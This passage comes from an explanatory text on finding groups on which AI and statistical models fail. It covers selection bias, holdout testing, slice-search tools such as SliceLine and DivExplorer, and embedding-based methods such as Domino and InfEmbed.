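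*MUSE* (2025), which concerns experiments with several treatments, calls this the *winner's curse*, in which estimates selected for being large tend to exceed the true effect. It applies to real gaps too. A group with a true gap of eight points is more likely to top the list if chance raises its measured gap to twelve than if chance lowers it to four. According to *Assessing the Most Vulnerable Subgroup to Type II Diabetes* (2022), a study of which patients a cholesterol drug harms most, the bias is greatest when the two worst-affected groups are equally harmed, because chance then determines which one ranks first.

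Statisticians can estimate the exaggeration and subtract it, but the correction is imperfect. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) derives such a correction for clinical trials. When the leading candidates are close, it removes most of the bias and leaves an error of about the same order as the standard error. Measuring the chosen group again on fresh data avoids the problem, because the luck that helped get it chosen doesn't carry over.

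### Decoys and a second look

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, combine shuffling with a second measurement in a procedure called JANUS. It starts from a list of yes/no properties of test questions, such as "the question is long", and checks whether a language model's error rate differs between questions with and without each property. The auditor must fix the list without looking at the errors in the data that will test it. The procedure then runs as follows:

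1. The auditor splits the questions into a *discovery set*, for selecting suspicious groups, and a *holdout set*, for checking them.
2. On the discovery set, the auditor calculates the performance gap for every property.
3. The auditor makes *decoys* by taking a property at random and shuffling its yes/no labels across the questions. A decoy has as many members as the property it came from but can have no real connection with the errors.
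4. The auditor uses the decoys to set a threshold, and every property whose gap reaches it goes on to the holdout set.
5. JANUS confirms a property if its gap on the holdout set points the same way, is at least ten percentage points and rests on enough questions.

To set the threshold, the auditor tries the size of each real gap in turn. Say there are *L* real properties and *K* decoys. At a given threshold, *R* real properties and *D* decoys have gaps at least that large. If no property mattered, about *L* × *D*/*K* of the real ones would pass by luck. The *estimated false discovery proportion* is therefore:

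(*L*/*K*) × *D* / *R*

For example, if 10 of 40 properties and 5 of 200 decoys pass a threshold, the estimate is (40/200) × 5 / 10 = 0.10. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which the estimate is 10% or less. If no threshold meets that limit, no properties go forward.

Repantis and colleagues tried it on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. They began with 160 questions in which they had planted a difficulty. Each question asked for a renewal code in a document full of tables. In the easy version, one table linked the project directly to its code. In the hard version, the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. The model got 102 questions right, and in several of its errors it stopped halfway and gave the name of the vendor or the subsidiary. JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties on the list:

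| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Gap on discovery set | Gap on holdout set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain of lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusable rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, confusable rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, tables flattened into text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
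| Needed rows near the end of their tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The gaps are in percentage points. Five of the six properties involve the long chain, so they amount to one finding. The sixth marks questions on which the model did better. The three largest gaps on the discovery set shrank on the holdout set, while the three smallest grew, as the winner's curse would predict.

The team then ran JANUS on two public benchmarks where the true patterns are unknown. MuSiQue has questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about long documents. The model answered 84 of 150 questions correctly on the first and 56 of 115 on the second. JANUS tested seven properties on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2 and confirmed none. From the same answers, SliceLine, an algorithm that searches tables for failing groups, returned groups with error rates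 of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2. An auditor who saw only those error rates might well have looked for a cause.

In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, a large gap mostly disappeared on new data. Of 34 properties, 20 had a gap of at least ten points on the discovery set, but only one had a larger gap than 95% of the decoys. Questions dense with names had an error rate 36 points lower than the others. On the holdout set, the difference was 5 points. The property's p-value of 0.008 would have looked convincing if it had been the only one tested, but the Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment for 34 tests raised it to 0.28. The true difference may not be zero, but most of the 36 points were probably due to chance.

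### What JANUS gets wrong

The decoys had no advantage over older methods. Benjamini–Hochberg with a limit of 10%, followed by the same holdout check, confirmed the same six properties on the controlled questions and none on the public benchmarks. With a limit of 5%, it confirmed two, and max-T confirmed three.

Repantis and colleagues also measured how often the procedure reports something when nothing is there. They shuffled the errors 50,000 times, which destroys any real pattern, and ran both methods each time. The table gives the share of runs in which at least one false pattern passed both the discovery stage and the holdout check:

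| Data | Benjamini–Hochberg (10% limit) | JANUS |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled questions | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 1.4% | 8.5% |

JANUS did worst on LongBench v2 because it compared 41 properties with only 100 decoys. When no pattern is real, properties and decoys are all random labels, so the largest of the 141 gaps will belong to a property about 29% of the time (41/141). No decoy then reaches that gap, so the estimated share of false findings is zero and the property passes the discovery stage. In the shuffled data, at least one property passed in 23% of runs, close to this rough estimate. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut the rate of false confirmations from 8.4% to 3.7%. For both methods, the holdout check removed well over half of the runs with a false discovery.

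The opposite error is more worrying for anyone who reads "no confirmed patterns" as good news. The team simulated data with one real pattern and counted how often JANUS confirmed it:

| Sample sizes as in | True gap of 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Gap needed for about 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled questions | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
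| LongBench v2 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

A model that is wrong 40% of the time in general and 55% of the time on some type of question has a serious weakness, and JANUS would miss it in more than nine audits out of ten. The empty results on the public benchmarks are therefore only weak evidence that no such weaknesses exist. The simulated property also covered half the questions, which is the easiest case, and a rare group would be harder to detect.

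More data would help confirm gaps larger than ten points. Repantis and colleagues give a formula for the number of holdout questions needed to pass the ten-point check. For a true gap of 20 points over a base error rate of 40%, an 80% chance of passing requires about 70 questions if half belong to the group, and about 360 if only 5% do. These figures ignore the discovery stage, so a whole audit needs more. Even in a large sample, a pattern with a true gap of exactly ten points will pass only about half the time. One with a true gap of seven becomes less likely to pass as the data grow, because the measured gap gets closer to seven. An auditor who cares about seven-point gaps has to set a lower threshold before starting.

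The result also depends on which questions fall into each of the two sets. When the team repeated the split 200 times on the same answers, JANUS confirmed the long chain in all 200 splits but confirmed the weakest of the six original properties in only 132. It found nothing in 197 splits on MuSiQue and in 194 on LongBench v2.

### Tests or leads?

Researchers disagree about how much a subgroup result shows. Rauba and colleagues treat each slice as a hypothesis and test it, correcting for multiple testing if necessary. Liu and colleagues treat a subgroup gap only as a lead to confirm in a sample with sufficient power, because tests on small groups can miss real gaps and running many tests can produce false alarms.

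Clinical trials face the same statistical problem when a treatment fails overall and researchers look for a type of patient whom it helped, and their history supports caution. Bath and colleagues describe five stroke treatments for which a promising subgroup led to a second trial. None of the second trials confirmed the benefit, although the piracetam results were never published. In the first trial of glyceryl trinitrate, a drug that lowers blood pressure, patients treated within six hours had about half the odds of a worse outcome (p = 0.004). This subgroup included at most 273 of about 4,000 patients, and time to treatment was one of 15 subgroup factors. In the next trial, with 1,149 patients treated very early, the drug showed no benefit and the results leaned slightly towards harm. Bath and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such leads fail.

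A wider survey suggests that weak subgroup claims are common. Sherry, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, reviewed 379 cancer trials that together tested 4,148 subgroup effects. Only one trial corrected for multiple testing. The trials produced 101 claims that a treatment worked differently in some group. Sherry and colleagues rated the credibility of 93% of these claims as low or very low, and rated none as high. Trials that missed their main goal tested about two more subgroup effects on average than trials that met it.

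A subgroup result can be a test rather than just a lead if the hypothesis came before the data were examined. The hospital that suspected its model of failing older patients had such a test, since it wrote down one hypothesis beforehand, checked it on 300 patients and got a *z* of 5. Medical guidelines make the same distinction. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* counts a subgroup analysis as planned in advance if the researchers documented it before examining the data, ideally with the direction of the expected effect. *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* recommends correcting for multiple testing when the hypotheses came first, and giving no p-values when they came from the data. For AI models, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) similarly separates certifying that a group fares worse from screening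 for groups to look at, and claims no control over false flags in the screening.

Holdout data let an auditor search for leads and test them in one study. On the discovery set, the auditor can read errors, try cut-offs and run searches, treating everything that turns up as a lead. The auditor then writes down the few best leads as exact rules and tests them on a holdout set that played no part in choosing them. The correction has to cover only those few tests, so testing five leads means a Bonferroni limit of 0.01, even if the search went through ten thousand slices. Bissoto and colleagues worked this way, finding their groups on about 22,000 X-rays and measuring the gaps on another 22,000.

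But splitting the data reduces statistical power. If the hospital divided its 2,000 patients in half, the *z* for the older patients would fall from about 5.0 to about 3.5 in each half, which is still strong evidence. The group of 30 would become two groups of 15, and the test would be nearly useless. For rare groups, Liu and colleagues are right in practice, and somebody has to collect more cases. A holdout set also works only once. If an auditor sees a lead fail, adjusts the rule and tries again on the same holdout patients, those patients become a second discovery set. And because both halves usually come from the same hospital, a confirmed gap may not exist at other hospitals.

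Some audits can't be split in advance because the auditor chooses the questions along the way, trying a few, noticing a weakness and asking more of the same kind. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that people who test language-model systems often use only 10 to 50 cases and decide as they go when to stop. Ordinary p-values aren't valid when testing stops this way, because a tester who checks the p-value after every case and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05 will eventually report a weakness even if the model has none.

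Their alternative works like a series of bets. Suppose a model should be right at least 90% of the time in every sizeable group, and the auditor bets that it is right only 70% of the time in the groups she picks. She starts with a stake of 1. Each wrong answer multiplies it by 3 (0.30/0.10), and each right answer by about 0.78 (0.70/0.90). If the model meets its target everywhere, her stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If it reaches 20, as it would after three wrong answers at the start, she can reject the claim that the model meets its target at the usual 5% level, whichever groups she chose and whenever she stopped.

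In some of the team's experiments, about 20 cases were enough to conclude firmly that the model falls below its target on some group. The method can reach that conclusion without identifying the group or estimating how far below the target the model falls. An auditor who wants to name the group and report its gap still needs enough new cases from that group to measure the gap.

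## How are failing groups found in tables by search?

A computer can test thousands of groups that nobody has thought of if the data form a table with a row for each patient and a column for each trait. Any combination of column values defines a slice and also describes it, such as "aged 65 or over and admitted as an emergency".

### Too many slices to count

Take a table with ten columns and four possible values in each:

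| Conditions in the description | Possible slices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 720 |
| 3 | 7,680 |
| 4 | 53,760 |
| Any number from 1 to 10 | 9,765,624 |

The last figure is 5¹⁰ − 1, because each column can either take one of its four values or be left out of the description. Most of these slices are too small to be useful. With 10,000 patients, a slice with four conditions contains about 39 patients on average, and nearly all the slices with ten conditions are empty.

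A search therefore has to skip most of the slices, but error rates alone don't show which ones are safe to skip. A slice with an ordinary error rate can contain a very bad smaller slice whose errors are offset by good results elsewhere. The following invented table shows a mild case. A model makes 100 errors on 1,000 patients:

| | Planned admission | Emergency admission |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 20 errors in 400 (5%) | 16 errors in 200 (8%) |
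| 65 or over | 24 errors in 300 (8%) | 40 errors in 100 (40%) |

The model fails on older emergency patients, but its error rate is only 16% for all older patients and 18.7% for all emergency patients. Someone who checked one column at a time would see two moderate gaps and miss the large one.

### SliceFinder stops at the first bad slice

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, present SliceFinder, which looks for large slices with short descriptions. It compares the model's *loss*, a penalty that grows as predictions get worse, inside a slice and outside it. The *effect size* expresses the gap relative to how much the loss varies between individuals:

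effect size = √2 × (mean loss inside − mean loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The search moves from general slices to specific ones:

1. It calculates the effect size of every slice with one condition.
2. It takes the slices that reach a threshold set by the user and tests them for statistical significance, starting with the largest.
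3. It reports the slices that pass and doesn't divide them any further.
4. It adds a condition to each of the other slices and repeats the process, until it has found as many slices as the user asked for.

In the invented table, with a loss of 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the effect size is 0.32 for older patients, 0.38 for emergency patients and 0.86 for older emergency patients. With a threshold of 0.4, neither broad group qualifies, so the search continues and finds older emergency patients. With a threshold of 0.3, the search reports both broad groups and never examines older emergency patients, the group on which the model fails.

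Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis produced the same problem on a larger scale in *Looking for Trouble*. They made a table of 50,000 rows and ten yes/no columns, and planted errors in rows where the first three columns had the same value. With its default settings, SliceFinder returned six slices with two conditions each and stopped. It found the two real slices, which have three conditions each, only with the threshold raised to 1.65.

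SliceFinder uses *alpha-investing* to correct for multiple testing, because the usual corrections are hard to apply when the number of tests isn't known in advance. The search starts with a budget of allowed false-positive risk, draws on it for each test and adds to it after each significant result. This is meant to keep the expected number of false discoveries below a set fraction of the expected number of discoveries. SliceFinder risks the whole budget on each test, on the assumption that the large slices it tests first are the most likely to be real. An early non-significant result therefore leaves little or no budget for later tests.

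Chung and colleagues tried it on a model that predicts whether people in US census data earn more than $50,000. The top five slices were married people (14,065 of about 30,000), husbands (12,463), wives (1,406), and people with a capital gain of exactly $3,103 (94) or $4,386 (67). The married slice consists largely of the husbands and wives, so the list contains fewer than five separate findings.

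### SliceLine weighs errors against size

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, objected that SliceFinder's stopping rule might hide the most interesting slices. Their method gives each slice a single score:

score = α × (error rate in slice / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (rows in table / rows in slice − 1)

The first part rewards a high error rate, the second penalises a small slice, and the user sets the weight α between 0 and 1. SliceLine returns the slices with the highest scores above zero. For the invented table, the scores are:

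| Group | Patients | Error rate | Score with α = 0.95 | Score with α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over | 400 | 16% | 0.50 | −0.24 |
| Emergency | 300 | 18.7% | 0.71 | −0.41 |
| 65 or over and emergency | 100 | 40% | 2.40 | −1.80 |

With α = 0.95, the older emergency patients come out far ahead. With α = 0.6, no group scores above zero, so SliceLine returns nothing. Some algebra shows why. If *w* is the slice's share of the rows and *q* its share of the errors, the score is positive only when

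(*q* − *w*) / (1 − *w*) > (1 − α) / α

To score above zero, a slice with 10% of the rows therefore needs about 15% of all the errors when α is 0.95, but more than 70% when α is 0.6. At 0.5, even a slice with every error in the table scores zero. Sagadeeva and Boehm used 0.95 in most of their experiments, but the documentation for the Python version, SliceLine's *Slicefinder*, lists 0.6 as the default. Someone who keeps the default could easily conclude that a model has no weak groups when it does.

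SliceLine avoids scoring every slice by working out the best score a slice could have. Adding a condition can only remove rows, so a combination can't have more patients or more errors than any broader group that contains it. Before counting the older emergency patients, SliceLine can work out that there are at most 300 of them, with at most 56 errors. A slice of 56 patients with all 56 errors would score 7.7, so the search has to count this combination. When the best possible score is below those of the top slices found so far, SliceLine can skip the slice and every narrower slice inside it. It also skips slices below a minimum size, normally 1% of the rows and at least 32.

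This pruning never discards a top-scoring slice, so the search returns exactly the top slices by this score. Sagadeeva and Boehm ran the search on advertising data with 192 million rows and about 76 million distinct column values. Only 209 of those values were common enough to use, and the search covered every combination of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes on a cluster of computers. Pruning is less effective when columns are correlated, because adding a condition removes few rows. On three other datasets, they had to stop at three or four conditions.

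SliceLine doesn't test for significance. Sagadeeva and Boehm thought that the minimum group size and a person's inspection of the results would make false discoveries unlikely. The experiments by Repantis and colleagues give reason to doubt this. The LongBench v2 group with 93% errors consisted of questions with a relatively short document, few names, and a lot of wording shared between question and document. An auditor could probably invent a reason why such questions are hard, but JANUS confirmed none of the properties it tested on this benchmark.

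### DivExplorer measures every common slice

Pastor and colleagues avoid both early stopping and a weight such as α. Their tool, DivExplorer, measures every slice above a minimum size and reports its *divergence*:

divergence = rate in slice − rate in whole table

The rate can be the error rate or a more specific rate such as the *false-positive rate*, the share of actual negatives that the model classifies as positive. DivExplorer finds the slices by *frequent pattern mining*, a family of methods for finding items that often occur together. A combination can be common only if all its parts are common, so these methods can discard rare values early. DivExplorer counts the model's errors during the same search, which adds little time.

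In the invented table, the divergence in error rate is 6 points for older patients, 8.7 for emergency patients and 30 for older emergency patients. A search with a minimum group size of 15% of the rows would exclude this last group.

DivExplorer also divides a slice's divergence among its conditions, using the *Shapley value* from game theory. A condition's Shapley value is the divergence it adds, averaged over every possible order of adding the conditions. Being 65 or over adds 6 points on its own and 21.3 points on top of emergency admission, for an average of 13.7. Emergency admission accounts for the other 16.3 points.

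Pastor and colleagues applied DivExplorer to COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Among 6,172 defendants, the false-positive rate was 8.8% overall but 30.8% for African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences. The number of prior offences contributed most to the gap, followed by race, while sex contributed little. Because DivExplorer measures all the common slices, it can also show where a gap shrinks. The false-positive rate for African-American men was 6.2 percentage points above the overall rate, but only 0.9 points above it for those with no prior offences.

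Measuring every slice above a minimum size produces long lists. On census data, DivExplorer found 4,534 slices that each covered at least 5% of the people. Pastor and colleagues cut these to 40 by removing any slice whose divergence changed by no more than five points when they dropped one of its conditions. They report a test statistic for each slice but don't correct for the number of slices. Sivaraman and colleagues treat such searches as exploration rather than hypothesis testing. Their tool, Divisi, searches approximately to save time and lets users re-rank the slices by different measures.

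### Finding the cut-off in a column of numbers

SliceFinder, SliceLine and DivExplorer all need someone to divide numerical columns, such as age, into ranges first. If a model does badly on one range and that range is split, the model must do at least as badly on one of the parts. But that part contains fewer people, so it may fall below the minimum group size.

Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, adapts a method that test designers use to find exam questions that are unfairly hard for some group. It doesn't need ranges. To check age, FairTree sorts everyone from youngest to oldest and adds up their prediction errors one by one, after subtracting the average error from each:

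*W*(*k*) = (sum of the first *k* values of [error − average error]) / (*s* × √*n*)

Here *n* is the number of people and *s* is the standard deviation of the errors. If age makes no difference, the running total stays fairly close to zero. If the model's predictions are too high for everyone under 25, the total climbs until age 25 and then falls back. A peak or trough further than 1.358 from zero is significant at the 5% level, and its position gives the cut-off. A single test covers all cut-offs, so the auditor doesn't need to correct for testing each one.

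FairTree then runs a similar test on the squared errors to separate two kinds of failure. An essay-scoring model, for example, shows *bias* if it consistently marks non-native speakers too low, and high *variance* if it marks some of them correctly and others almost at random. Debelak suggests changing the training objective to fix bias, and collecting more or better data to reduce variance. The algorithm splits the data at the strongest cut-off and repeats the search in each part, producing a tree of groups.

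In simulations with 500 essays, half of them in a group with a moderate bias, FairTree detected the bias in 94% of runs and SliceLine, with α = 0.9, in 34%. When there was no bias, FairTree raised a false alarm in 3% of runs and SliceLine in 26%. With α = 0.6, SliceLine never found anything, which is unsurprising because a group containing half the essays would have needed to account for more than 83% of the total error to be reported. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SliceLine, because α is a weight and was not meant to control false alarms.

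FairTree still often misses bias in small groups. It detected a bias 91% of the time when the affected group had 100 of the 500 essays, but detected a slightly larger bias only 32% of the time when the group had 50. It can also attribute a bias to the wrong column. In one simulation, boys and girls tended to choose different essay topics, and the model marked down essays on only one topic. FairTree always detected a problem, but it identified the topic as the cause in only 66% of runs.

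Debelak also altered a model's predictions on census data, adding a constant error for people under 25 and random noise for people who worked more than 55 hours a week. FairTree flagged both columns and ignored a control column of shuffled ages. But it labelled both problems as a mixture of bias and variance, probably because even tiny differences are statistically significant in a large sample. A slower version based on shuffling labelled them correctly, although it had detected far fewer problems in the simulations. When Debelak grouped ages by decade, FairTree put the cut-off at 35 instead of 25, and SliceLine missed both problems and returned the group "men". FairTree's clearest improvement is therefore that it doesn't need numbers grouped into ranges, while its labelling of problems as bias or variance is less dependable.

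### AFISP starts from the worst patients

Searching even pairs of conditions becomes slow when a table has hundreds of columns. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, AFISP, that instead first finds the patients on whom a model does worst and then looks for short descriptions of them.

The researchers tested a model they had built to predict which hospital patients will die or need intensive care. They based it on a system used at 19 hospitals and trained it on data from one hospital. The evaluation data covered 60,998 patient encounters at five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network. Subgroup descriptions could use 91 features, including age, sex, how and when the patient arrived, and more than 80 medical conditions.

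AFISP worked in three steps:

1. *Find the worst-performing fraction.* The algorithm estimated the average loss for patients with each combination of features and ranked the patients by it. The AUC (or AUROC) was 0.986 for everyone and fell to 0.919 for the worst 5%. Subbaswamy and colleagues set a minimum of 0.944, the score of a simpler model, and selected the worst 10% because the AUC there was below that minimum.
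2. *Learn short rules.* A program called SIRUS built many decision trees to distinguish the worst 10% from everyone else. It kept rules of up to three conditions that appeared in at least 2.2% of the trees.
3. *Check each rule.* The team measured the AUC for all patients who fitted a rule, including those outside the worst 10%. It kept rules with an AUC significantly below 0.944, after a correction for multiple testing, and an effect size of at least 0.4.

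Thirteen groups remained, including these:

| Group | Patients | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) |
| Sepsis and anaemia | 606 | 0.85 (0.82–0.88) |
| Acute respiratory failure | 1,137 | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) |
| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |
| Nonspecific lung disease, no infection | 422 | 0.92 (0.90–0.95) |
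| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |

The groups overlap heavily. Eight of the 13 involve nonspecific lung disease or acute respiratory failure, and adding "no bronchitis" to acute respiratory failure removes only 42 patients. Two groups have the same published description, "nonspecific lung disease and hypoxemia" (low blood oxygen), but different sizes and scores, so at least one description must be wrong.

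Subbaswamy and colleagues found and tested the groups on the same 60,998 encounters, with no confirmation on separate data and no data from outside the hospital network. Their correction covers the rules they tested but not the earlier selection of the worst patients, so the gaps are probably somewhat exaggerated. The largest gaps are probably not due to chance, but the weaker ones are less certain. The interval for lung disease without infection includes the 0.944 minimum, which is hard to reconcile with the reported p-value below 0.0001.

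The AUC may also make the model look worse on these patients than it is. Across a whole hospital, many of the pairs being compared consist of a gravely ill patient and a nearly well one, and these are easy to rank. Few pairs are that easy when all the patients have sepsis, so even a good model would probably score lower.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also ran SliceFinder on the same data. Of 34,716 possible slices with one or two conditions, it flagged 748, which they say included all 13 AFISP groups. That doesn't fit their reported settings, because they set SliceFinder's minimum slice size to 400 and two of the 13 groups have about 310 patients. Most of the 748 slices resembled at least one AFISP group, so AFISP's shorter list is easier to review and loses fairly little.

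To measure how often each method finds a failing group, the team planted one in simulated data. They generated 10,000 cases with ten yes/no features and randomly flipped half the labels in a group defined by two of the features. Over 50 trials, SliceFinder found the group about 95% of the time and AFISP about 83%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.073). The planted group contained a quarter of all the cases, so these rates are weak evidence of how well either method finds rare groups. AFISP was faster, and its speed advantage grew as the team increased the number of features to 5,000.

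### Would more data close the gap?

A developer who finds a failing group needs to know whether collecting more examples of it would help. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested this for patients with anaemia and lung disease. They kept the rest of the training data fixed, added different numbers of patients from this group, retrained the model each time and plotted its AUC for the group. They averaged the results over ten random selections of patients. A rising curve suggests that more data would help. If the curve stays flat, developers can try a more flexible model or give the model new information about each patient.

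The curve rose, and with 2,000 training patients from the group, the model did about as well on it as on many of the other 12 groups. The model's overall AUC also improved. Subbaswamy and colleagues call the gap largely fixable, but the model also did badly on those other groups, which is why they were on the list. Some of the improvement may have come from learning about new hospitals, because the original model had trained on one hospital, the added patients came from the other four, and the test data covered all five. Adding patients without the condition from those same hospitals would have helped to separate this effect from that of adding patients from the group.

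### Someone still chooses the columns

AFISP searched automatically, but people chose the 91 features it searched. Their list of demographic traits contained age and sex but not race, so the search could not have reported a racial gap directly. SliceFinder, SliceLine, DivExplorer and FairTree are also limited to the features they are given. None of them could have found the group of collapsed lungs without chest drains until somebody had looked at the X-rays and added a column for drains. A group also needs enough members in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model that fails on patients with HIV. No search could discover that failure if the evaluation data contained few or no such patients.

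## How are failing groups found in images and text that have no columns?

A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of brightness values, and a condition on a single pixel, such as "row 200, column 310 is dark", doesn't describe anything a doctor would recognise. News stories and online comments have the same problem. Researchers therefore search the embedding, where similar items have similar numbers. An algorithm called a *slice discovery method* looks for clusters of similar items on which the model is often wrong. A person or another program then works out what the items in each cluster have in common.

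Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered X-rays with k-means and considered the model's errors only after the clusters were finished. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that adding the model's loss to each embedding as one more number before clustering often fails too, probably because the many other numbers outweigh the loss.

### Domino, step by step

Most later work uses Domino as its point of comparison. Domino needs a trained classifier and labelled examples, and it has three steps.

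Domino embeds ordinary photographs with CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. One network embeds images and the other embeds text, so that a picture ends up close to words that fit it. CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly, so the Domino team trained similar networks on chest X-rays and their radiology reports. They did the same for EEGs, which are recordings of brain activity. The images being audited don't need accompanying text.

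*Slice.* Domino then fits a *mixture model*, which assumes that every example comes from one of several hidden groups. Each group has a centre and a spread in the embedding, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. For an example with embedding *z*, label *y* and prediction *ŷ*, the model adds up the following product over all groups *j*:

P(*j*) × P(*z* | *j*) × P(*y* | *j*)^γ × P(*ŷ* | *j*)^γ

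The algorithm assigns each example to groups by probability, re-estimates the groups from those assignments, and repeats both steps to improve the fit.

The weight γ balances coherence against error. Suppose the model has labelled an image of a collapsed lung "healthy", and the image could belong to either of two groups. "Healthy" makes up 80% of the predictions in the first group and 40% in the second. If the image otherwise fits both groups equally well, it is twice as likely to belong to the first when γ is 1, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely when γ is 10. A high γ therefore produces groups in which the model makes the same kind of mistake, even if the images look less alike. Eyuboglu and colleagues used 10. They advise lowering γ if the groups seem incoherent and raising it if the model does well on them.

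Domino fits 25 groups and keeps those where the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of labels. If 90% of a group have a collapsed lung and the model flags only 30% of the group, the difference is |0.9 − 0.3| + |0.1 − 0.7| = 1.2. If a group had equal numbers of missed cases and false alarms, the difference would be zero, even if every prediction were wrong. Domino makes such groups less likely by starting each one with examples that almost all share a single outcome, such as missed cases.

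Domino's last step, *describe*, matches each group with a phrase from a prepared list, so it can't produce a description that isn't on the list. For one photo collection, the list consists of "a photo of ..." completed with each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia. For X-rays, it consists of 159,830 texts from radiology reports. Domino averages the embeddings of the images in the group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result (roughly, the one that points in the most similar direction). Without the subtraction, the best description of a group of misclassified birds might be "bird".

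### Loss, confidence and influence

Spotlight, an earlier method by d'Eon and colleagues, searches the embedding space of the model under test for the round region with the highest average loss. The region has a minimum size so that it can't shrink to a few bad errors. A missed case and a false alarm can have the same loss, so Spotlight may put both in one group, whereas Domino tends to separate them.

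Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that clustering is easier in fewer dimensions. Their method, PlaneSpot, handles one class at a time. It reduces the model's embedding to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third, and fits a mixture model to find clusters. It ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, so a large group with many errors can rank above a tiny one with a higher error rate.

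Two errors can look alike or have similar loss and still have different causes. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) presents InfEmbed, a method meant to group examples that are "wrong for the same reason". InfEmbed uses *influence functions*, which estimate how the loss on a test example would change if the developers removed one training example and retrained the model. Two test examples belong together if the same training examples help or harm both. Each test example's list of influences would be as long as the training set, so InfEmbed compresses it, typically to 100 numbers, and runs k-means on the compressed lists.

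The calculation is easiest to follow when it covers only the model's last layer. Two examples are then similar to the extent that this product is large:

[(*y* − *p*) · (*y*′ − *p*′)] × [*x* · *x*′]

Here *x* is the example's embedding, *y* its true label written as ones and zeros, and *p* the predicted probabilities. Suppose the model gives a sick patient a 10% chance of being sick, so that *y* − *p* is (0.9, −0.9). When this patient is compared with another missed in the same way, the first bracket is 1.62. It is 0.09 for a sick patient correctly given a 95% chance, and −1.62 for a healthy patient given a 90% chance. Missed cases with similar embeddings therefore tend to be grouped together and separated from false alarms, and nobody has to choose a weight like γ.

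InfEmbed can also list the training examples that most hurt the model's performance on a group. In one group of misclassified photographs, most of the pictures showed vine snakes or analogue clocks. The most harmful training images all contained clock hands, which look rather like thin snakes. Wang and colleagues ran InfEmbed on a model that sorts news stories into four topics. In one group, the model classified all 45 business stories as world news, perhaps because they mentioned countries. In another group, which had 139 stories, nearly all were labelled "science and technology" but the model classified them as business. Many were about technology companies, so the labels may have been wrong rather than the model.

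| Method | What it clusters | How errors enter |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | Embeddings from CLIP or a similar model | True label and prediction, weighted by γ |
| Spotlight | The tested model's own embeddings | Loss |
| PlaneSpot | A two-dimensional map of the tested model's embeddings | Confidence in the correct class |
| InfEmbed | Influences of the training examples | Part of the influence calculation |

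### Planting failures to find

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's failures, so researchers plant some and count how many a method finds. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 set-ups, each with a dataset, a model trained on it and at least one planted failure. Of these, 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used EEGs. The team caused the failures in three ways:

- *Rare groups:* they cut a subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class.
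- *Correlations:* they selected the data so that the label tended to go with another trait, as collapsed lungs go with chest drains.
- *Noisy labels:* they gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of a subclass.

They kept a set-up only if the model's accuracy was more than 10 points lower on the planted group. To score a method, they took the ten examples that best fitted each discovered group and counted how many came from the planted group. The method's score, called *precision-at-10*, was based on its best group.

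Domino found 36% of the planted groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In about 35% of cases, its first description was the group's exact name or a synonym. This test used only photographs, and the rate ranged from 34.7% for rare groups to 41.0% for correlations. The right name was among the top ten descriptions about half the time.

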